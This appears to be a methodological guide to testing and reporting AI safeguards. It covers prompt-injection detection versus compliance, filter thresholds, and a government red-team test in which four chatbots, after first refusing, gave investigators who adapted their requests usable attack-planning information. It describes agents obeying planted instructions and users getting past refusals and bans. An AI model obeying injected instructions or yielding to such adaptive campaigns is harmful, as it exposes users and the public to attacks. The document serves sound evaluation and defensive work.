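| Reasoning setting | Flagged, not followed | Flagged, followed | Not flagged, not followed | Not flagged, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 90 | 4 | 86 | 20 |
| High | 150 | 14 | 26 | 10 |

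The model flags 82% of the planted instructions with high reasoning and 47% with reasoning off, but it follows 24 of them under either setting. A developer who published only the detection rates would report a real improvement in detection without revealing that users were no better protected from these attacks.

When an agent neither flags nor follows an instruction, the result is hard to interpret. The agent may have recognised the instruction and ignored it, never reached that part of the page, or lacked the tool needed to carry it out. Testers should confirm that the agent read the relevant text and could have acted on it.

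The test also needs pages with legitimate instructions, such as a request that schools email the museum to confirm their numbers. If an agent flags these as attacks, its users may start to ignore its warnings.

A claim that a model "stopped 95% of prompt injections" is ambiguous. The figure could be the share of injected instructions that the model flagged, the share it did not follow, or the share that caused no harm after filters had also acted. A report that gives the figure should also include the model version, reasoning setting, active filters and number of attempts per page.

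### Filter thresholds and false alarms

Filters usually screen a very large number of mostly harmless conversations, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The old version of a filter catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A new version catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

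| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 80 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 999 | About 500 |
| Precision (share of alerts that are correct) | 8% | 14% |

The new filter has better precision but misses twice as many harmful conversations. A provider could truthfully announce that it had halved false alarms and made alerts more accurate, but readers would also need the number of missed conversations to judge whether the filter still stopped misuse.

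Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful. Let *s* be the share of harmful conversations that the filter catches, *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, and *π* the base rate. Then:

precision = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The next table applies the formula to the same two filters.

| Base rate | Precision, old filter | Precision, new filter |
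|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 61.8% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

If half the conversations in a test set were harmful, both filters would have a precision of about 99%, even though most of their alerts would be wrong in the example with 100,000 conversations. A published precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. The catch rate and false-alarm rate are more useful because a reader can use them to estimate precision at a different base rate, if the conversations are of a similar kind.

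Most filters score each conversation and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful conversations through. The new filter in the example could be the same classifier as the old one with a higher threshold. To find out whether the classifier has improved, a tester should adjust both versions to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many harmful conversations they catch. If the old version catches 85% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the new one is worse at that rate.

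The best threshold depends on what happens after an alert. In the example, the old filter catches ten more harmful conversations than the new one but raises about 500 more false alarms, or 50 for each extra harmful conversation caught. If the filter blocks conversations automatically, about 500 more harmless users don't get an answer. If people instead spend two minutes reviewing each alert, the reviews take about 36 hours with the old filter and 19 with the new one. The extra 17 hours may be worthwhile when the harm is severe.

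A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose a slower model reviews the old filter's 1,089 alerts and confirms 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones. About 86 correct alerts and 50 false ones remain, so precision rises from 8% to 63%. Testers have to measure the second model's error rates on conversations that the first filter flagged, because these are usually harder to judge than a random sample.

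Measuring small false-alarm rates takes many harmless conversations. In a test with 1,000 of them, the old filter would raise about ten false alarms and the new one about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tester would need about 4,700 harmless conversations per version, in separate samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 200 harmful conversations per version would be enough to detect the fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%.

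Harmful conversations that a filter misses are hard to find in ordinary use because they raise no alert. With the old filter, only ten of the 98,911 unflagged conversations are harmful, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would probably find none. Testers therefore need a separate set of known harmful conversations to estimate how many the filter misses.

### What happens after detection

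Even a correct alert may not lead to effective action. According to beSpacific, OpenAI staff flagged the attacker's use of ChatGPT months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the company banned the account but did not contact the police. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that OpenAI said the violations did not show "credible and imminent planning" and so fell below its threshold for a referral. The attacker got around the ban by opening a second account.

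OpenAI's system had detected a violation in this case, so it would have counted as a success in a test that measured only detection. The company applied one threshold for banning the account and a higher one for contacting the police. One case isn't enough to judge whether the higher threshold was too high in general, because lowering it would also lead the company to report more harmless users. The case does show that a ban offers limited protection if the provider can't recognise the same person on a new account.

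Newsroom America describes a similar gap in the later ChatGPT test. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child appeared to be in crisis, but according to the researchers, this almost never happened. ChatGPT may have missed the crisis, detected it without the alert threshold being met, or sent an alert that didn't reach the parent. An outside tester can't tell which of these happened, but a provider can check its logs and record how many conversations reached each stage.

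## Reporting inconsistent results without overstating them

A safeguard often works in some of the conditions tested and fails in others. A report overstates such a result if it says simply that "the model refuses these requests" or that "the safeguards do not work". Both statements also omit the model version, settings and prompts used in the test, so readers may apply the result to systems that nobody tested.

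### The parts of a report, in order

| Part | What it should contain | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Configuration and date | The full record made before testing | Readers apply the result to another version or access route |
| 2. Prompts | Their number, subjects and language, who wrote them, and how and when the tester chose them | Prompts chosen because they once failed make the failure rate look too high |
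| 3. Runs | Runs per prompt, and every attempt, including lost and excluded ones | One failure in three attempts looks the same as one in 3,000 |
| 4. Judge | Who or what labelled the responses, the definition of a harmful answer, and the judge's measured errors | Readers mistake a strict judge for an unsafe model |
| 5. Results by cell | Counts and intervals for each combination of settings, for harmful and harmless prompts | Readers cannot tell a real difference from chance |
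| 6. Worst cell and average | Both figures side by side | A good average hides a combination that often fails |
| 7. Untested conditions | The versions, routes, languages and kinds of user that readers might assume the test covered | Readers treat "not tested" as "safe" |
| 8. Claim | One or two sentences that go no further than parts 1 to 7 | Readers remember a conclusion that the data do not support |

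The tester should write the claim last, even if it comes first in the published version, because every other part limits what the claim can cover.

The meaning of a result depends on how the tester chose the prompts. Suppose a report lists 100 prompts, 30 of which got harmful answers. If the tester drew the 100 at random from a larger collection, the failure rate for that collection is about 30%. If the tester tried 2,000 prompts and published the 100 most interesting, including all the failures, the failure rate is 1.5% of the 2,000.

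Some testers keep changing their requests until they succeed or run out of time, instead of using a fixed list of prompts. For these tests, the report should count campaigns, where a campaign is one tester's whole effort against one system. It should give the number of campaigns, the time limit, the number of requests in each campaign, the testers' experience, and how many campaigns succeeded. It should also count the campaigns that testers abandoned.

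### Five overstated claims

These examples use invented results from tests of whether a chat model will forge a parent's sick note.

| Overstated claim | What is wrong with it | Supportable claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses to forge sick notes." | It turns a past rate into a promise | "On 3 March 2026, the March version refused 392 of 400 requests to forge a sick note, sent once each through the API with reasoning off (98%; 95% interval 96% to 99%)." |
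| "The safeguards do not work." | It ignores every request that the safeguards stopped | "The safeguards stopped 60 of one tester's 80 requests, but the tester still got a usable forged note within two hours." |
| "The update fixed the problem." | It extends a result on old requests to new ones | "The June version refused all eight requests that the March version had not refused, in five runs each. The testers tried no new wordings." |
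| "Product A is safer than Product B." | It gives no measure of safety and leaves out over-refusal | "On the same 400 harmful prompts, Product A gave harmful answers 3 percentage points less often than Product B (95% interval 1 to 5 points). It also refused 4 points more of the harmless prompts." |
| "Anyone can get a forged note from this chatbot." | It extends a few testers' results to everyone | "Two of ten testers without special training got a forged note within an hour (95% interval 3% to 56%)." |

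Headlines rarely have room for the longer versions, but a short sentence can still be accurate if it uses the past tense and names what was tested, as in "March version refused 98% of test requests". Changing "refused" to "refuses" would present the measurement as a prediction of what the next user will see.

### The GAO's test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released a much-quoted safeguard test on 18 November 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO used survey and web traffic data to select ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two to one about attacking the electrical grid.

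*AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that investigators tested each platform once. All four refused at first, but each took less than 12 hours to give information that GAO considered usable. The investigators then checked what they safely could through research, site visits and interviews with experts. They found the plans largely viable, although *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions errors such as misplaced roads.

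*A Weak First Lock* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. At least two of these names, Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series, cover several models, so a later tester would not know which ones to use for a comparison.

### What four failures establish

The test shows that in spring 2026 each of the four platforms gave a determined investigator, at least once, information that GAO judged useful for planning an attack. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, concluded that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). By saying "not fully", he claims only what the evidence supports.

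Four successes in four campaigns are also evidence against a low success rate. If investigators with GAO's skill and time had a 10% chance of success against each platform, all four campaigns would succeed in about one in 10,000 such tests. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 40% to 100%, provided that the campaigns were independent and GAO ran no others. For a single platform, one success in one campaign gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%, so the rate for that platform remains almost unknown.

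GAO accepted most of these limits. According to MeriTalk, it conceded to Anthropic that the results describe only the products of that spring, that four tests are too few to be statistically significant, and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms. Suppose one platform gave usable information after four hours in the first scenario, and another after ten hours in the second. The second platform might have stronger safeguards, or its scenario might be harder. Random assignment would balance such differences over many tests, but GAO ran only two tests in each scenario.

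The Center for Countering Digital Hate collected enough responses from each of the ten chatbots it tested to estimate rates, so ASIS International could report that eight of them helped in more than half of their responses. GAO's test does not support a similar estimate for any product.

GAO's test also doesn't show that the safeguards had no effect. One of the companies discussed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with GAO. By the company's count, about a third received harmless answers, a third received refusals and a third led the model to suggest something less harmful, FedScoop reports. The safeguards may have delayed the investigators by several hours or only a few minutes. To measure the delay, GAO would have needed to run campaigns against the same models with the safeguards off.

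Some apparent safeguards are hard to interpret. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), two platforms removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. Another platform suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. A suspension that late can prevent further help but can't take back information the user already has.

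Walsh overstated the evidence when he said that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". Four systems failed to do this reliably in the test, but that doesn't show that no system can. Hassan's statement that a terrorist can get a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours also goes too far, because the investigators were a different kind of user and the models have changed since the test. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

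### Counting responses or campaigns

OpenAI's reply to GAO shows how the failure rate can depend on the unit counted. The company reviewed 325 responses and identified three that fell short of its policies. If those were the only three, 0.9% of responses failed. But the campaign against ChatGPT succeeded, so the failure rate by campaign was one out of one.

Both figures can be correct, but they measure different things. The rate per response measures how often the safeguard failed on the requests sent. The result per campaign is closer to what matters for deliberate misuse, because someone planning an attack needs only a few useful answers and can ignore hundreds of refusals.

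The 0.9% figure also depends on OpenAI as the judge. Several responses that each look harmless can add up to a harmful plan, and a judge who reads one response at a time would miss this. A tester who expects this problem should have the judge label the whole conversation as well as each response.

OpenAI also objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and other sources. The objection is fair because MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. "ChatGPT wrote an attack plan" would therefore be a stronger claim than "investigators used ChatGPT's answers to build one". GAO referred OpenAI to further information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. A table showing whether each part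 of a plan came from the model, the investigators or another source would make the division clear without revealing dangerous details.

### What replaying old requests can show

OpenAI gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the same requests that had produced the 325 responses. The company says the model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and that it refused the requests behind the three unsatisfactory responses. IBTimes UK notes that the report contains no independent verification of these results.

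A replay is a paired comparison on a fixed set of prompts. If OpenAI ran the requests under comparable conditions and judged both sets of answers the same way, the result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra handles those particular requests more safely. A replay is a useful check on whether a known failure persists, and a provider should run one after every report of this kind.

The three refusals are much weaker evidence, because OpenAI picked those requests after the old model had failed on them. If GPT-6 Astra refused each of the three once, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for such requests is still 63%.

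When the requests come from a conversation, the tester can keep the old model's replies or let the new model write its own. If the new model writes its own, the user's next message may no longer make sense. A report should specify which method the tester used.

The biggest limit of a replay is that a real user would adapt. In a campaign, the user chooses each request, *x*ₜ, in light of everything so far:

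*x*ₜ = *g*(*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *y* stands for the model's replies and *g* for the user's way of choosing what to try next. A replay keeps every *x* fixed even when the replies change. But when GAO's investigators met refusals in spring 2026, they changed their requests. If GPT-6 Astra had refused an earlier request, they would probably have tried something else, and we can't tell from the replay whether that would have worked.

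Suppose a new version refuses all 325 old requests every time, but each newly written request has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard. A user who sends 325 new requests would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. Replaying the old requests would not reveal this weakness.

Testers need to run new campaigns to find out whether a user who adapts to the new version would fail. Suppose ten testers try the old version and ten others of similar skill try the new one, all with the same 12-hour limit. If nine succeed against the old version and three against the new one, the new version is probably harder to misuse (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.02). The 95% confidence interval for the success rate against the new version would still be wide, at 7% to 65%. Testers also have to run the comparison before the provider retires the old version.

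OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card reports static and multi-turn jailbreak tests in separate sections.

The replay is also weak evidence about later models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after finding regressions in jailbreak resistance. The adjustment may have solved the problem, but a result from GPT-6 Astra can't show that it did.

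### How far the companies' replies answer the findings

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who described the tested version as old and the GPT-6 family as considerably safer. The age of the tested models limits GAO's findings to spring 2026, but the claims of improvement are about new configurations, and each company needs new test results to support its claim.

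Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. Google also cited its policy against dangerous uses, which gives it grounds to act against an account but doesn't stop someone willing to break the rules.

SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, gave more detail in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The letter lists changes to training, moderation and the model's configuration. These might well make misuse harder, but a list of changes doesn't measure their effect. SpaceXAI also said that GAO's paid US accounts were lower-risk than free or foreign accounts, and that its moderation varies accordingly. That is a good reason not to apply the result to free accounts, but it doesn't weaken the finding for paid accounts, which someone planning an attack could also buy.

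Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system. The company said it layers its protections because any one of them can fail. Layering is sensible, but GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users of each product, so they presumably faced several layers at once and still got harmful content. To show that another layer would have prevented harm, Anthropic would need evidence such as data on how quickly its account enforcement detects similar campaigns.

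### The missing comparison with ordinary search

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline without a model, so the test couldn't measure uplift, meaning how much the chatbot adds to what a person could achieve without it. One way to define it is:

uplift = *P*(success | chatbot and search) − *P*(success | search only)

GAO measured neither probability with any precision. According to IBTimes UK, GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a blog post based on GAO's summary page, reports that GAO also claimed the platforms combined existing information within hours instead of weeks or months. Only the "hours" figure comes from the test. The comparison may be a reasonable expert judgement,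 but a report should label it as one.

A controlled study could randomly assign people to use search alone or search with a chatbot, and give both groups a harmless research task of similar difficulty. Suppose 14 of 20 people with the chatbot finish in time, compared with 6 of 20 without it. The estimated uplift is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 68. This result would still be only indirect evidence about uplift on dangerous tasks.

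Anthropic's objection limits what GAO can conclude about added danger, but it doesn't rebut the finding that the safeguards failed. An AI homework helper that forges a sick note has done something its safeguards should have prevented, even though templates are easy to find online. A report can establish a safeguard failure without measuring the added danger, as long as it keeps the two distinct.

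### What official guidance covers

Several public bodies have published guidance on AI evaluation, most of it about capabilities, or what a model can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on valid, transparent and reproducible testing. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

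A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results and safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests. Testers who follow it will still need other guidance on both.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan and comes with a template for developers. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case makes explicit the link between test results and the decision to release a model, so a critic can challenge a specific step.

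| Guidance | Status and date | Use in a safeguard report |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI 800-2 | Initial public draft; comments closed in March 2026 | General practice for automated benchmarks |
| Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3 | Published report, 2026 | Statistical models for uncertainty |
| NIST, AI 200-2 | Initial public draft, August 2026 | Designing an evaluation for a particular purpose |
| NAAIMES | Best-practice document, July 2026 | Excludes safeguard tests and interpretation |
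| *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* | UK AISI recommendations, 2025 | Planning and documenting a safeguard evaluation |
| Miller | Research paper, 2024 | Standard errors and paired comparisons |
| Larsen | Research paper, 2026 | At least three runs per prompt |

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a kind of statistical model that separates the effect of the tested system from the difficulty of each question. Applied to refusals, a simple version would be:

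log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*(configuration) + *u*(prompt)

Here *p* is the probability of refusal, *β* is how readily a configuration refuses, and *u* is how readily a particular prompt is refused. Fitting this statistical model uses all the runs in one analysis and shows which prompts are unusually difficult. The method has been demonstrated on 22 AI models and three capability benchmarks. A safeguard test may have very few failures, which makes these estimates less stable, so the tester should also publish the raw counts.

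NIST's other draft, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for building a custom evaluation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST (2026) asked for comments from people who run the tests and people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

The research papers are more specific than the official documents about numbers of runs and margins of error, but they have no official standing. A tester could use the UK institute's template for the overall plan and Miller's methods for the uncertainty. No official document listed here gives a complete format for reporting a mixed refusal result.

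### Withholding prompts while keeping a result checkable

Publishing the prompts from a successful attack could help others repeat it. GAO withheld its prompts and methods for this reason, and debated whether to publish the research at all. In *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Walsh told Cybernews that staying quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand".

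Withholding everything makes it impossible for outsiders to check the result. A tester can avoid this by giving different readers different levels of detail:

| Reader | What the tester can share |
|---|---|
| Public | Counts, subjects, selection rules, scoring rules, configuration and all harmless prompts |
| Provider | The harmful conversations from its own product, with times and model names |
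| Independent reviewer | All prompts, responses and labels, under a confidentiality agreement |

The reviewer can relabel a random sample of the saved responses without querying the model. If the model version is still available, the reviewer can also rerun some of the prompts. The public report should name the reviewer and give the level of agreement, since "independently verified" does not specify which of these checks was done, if any.

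A tester can also prove that nobody changed the withheld file later by publishing its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one character does. A reviewer who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The file should include a long random code so that nobody can use the hash to test guesses about its contents. Publishing one hash of the prompts before the first run and another of the complete results afterwards would also show that the tester didn't replace prompts along the way, although neither hash shows that the labels are correct.

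GAO's approach seems to have left some companies better able to check its findings than others. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked, and OpenAI had enough information to replay hundreds of requests. But Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings, and in its October letter it asked for more detail so it could reproduce them.

GAO also withheld which platform produced which result. This prevents readers from ranking the platforms when the data can't support it, and doesn't direct attackers to a particular product. But it also stops users and outside researchers from learning which product had a serious failure. Giving each company its own full results would solve part of this problem.

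A trusted body could also keep the prompts and run the tests itself. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST programme of this kind, which tests models on blind datasets. Keeping the data secret also makes it harder for developers to train on the test questions. The programme begins with image analysis rather than safeguards, participation is voluntary, and NIST has cautioned against reading too much into the early results, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A similar service for harmful prompts would let several providers take the same test without anyone publishing the prompts.

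### A model paragraph for a mixed result

The homework helper test in this paragraph is invented. The full configuration record and the counts for each prompt would go in an appendix.

> From 2 to 6 November 2026, we tested the October snapshot of the homework helper through the developer's API, using a new paid account, the operator's standard system prompt, default sampling settings and the standard filters, with fallback to other models off. Before testing, we randomly drew 200 English requests to forge school documents from a collection of 1,000. We ran each request five times in each of four combinations, with reasoning on or off and with or without an email tool. A judge model labelled every response. Two people checked every answer it marked as harmful and a random sample of 400 others. They found no harmful answers in that sample, so the judge may have missed up to about 0.7% of the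 rest. Without the tool, the harmful-compliance rate was 1% with reasoning on (95% interval 0.3% to 2.9%) and 2% with reasoning off (0.9% to 4.3%). With the tool, it was 3% with reasoning on (1.6% to 5.6%) and 14% with reasoning off (10.5% to 18.4%). The intervals allow for repeated runs of the same prompt but not for harmful answers that the judge missed. The unweighted average was 5%, little more than a third of the rate in the weakest combination. We tested that combination again with 100 new requests, five runs each, and the rate was 13% (8.5% to 19.4%). In the same combination, the model refused 4% of runs on 100 harmless requests, again with five runs each (1.8% to 8.5%). We did not test the website, later versions, other languages, long conversations or users who adapt after a refusal. We conclude that, through this API and with these filters, the October snapshot gave harmful answers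 to about one in seven requests of this kind when reasoning was off and the email tool was available, and to far fewer in the other three combinations. We withheld the harmful prompts, but gave the developer every conversation that produced a harmful answer and gave an independent reviewer the complete file.
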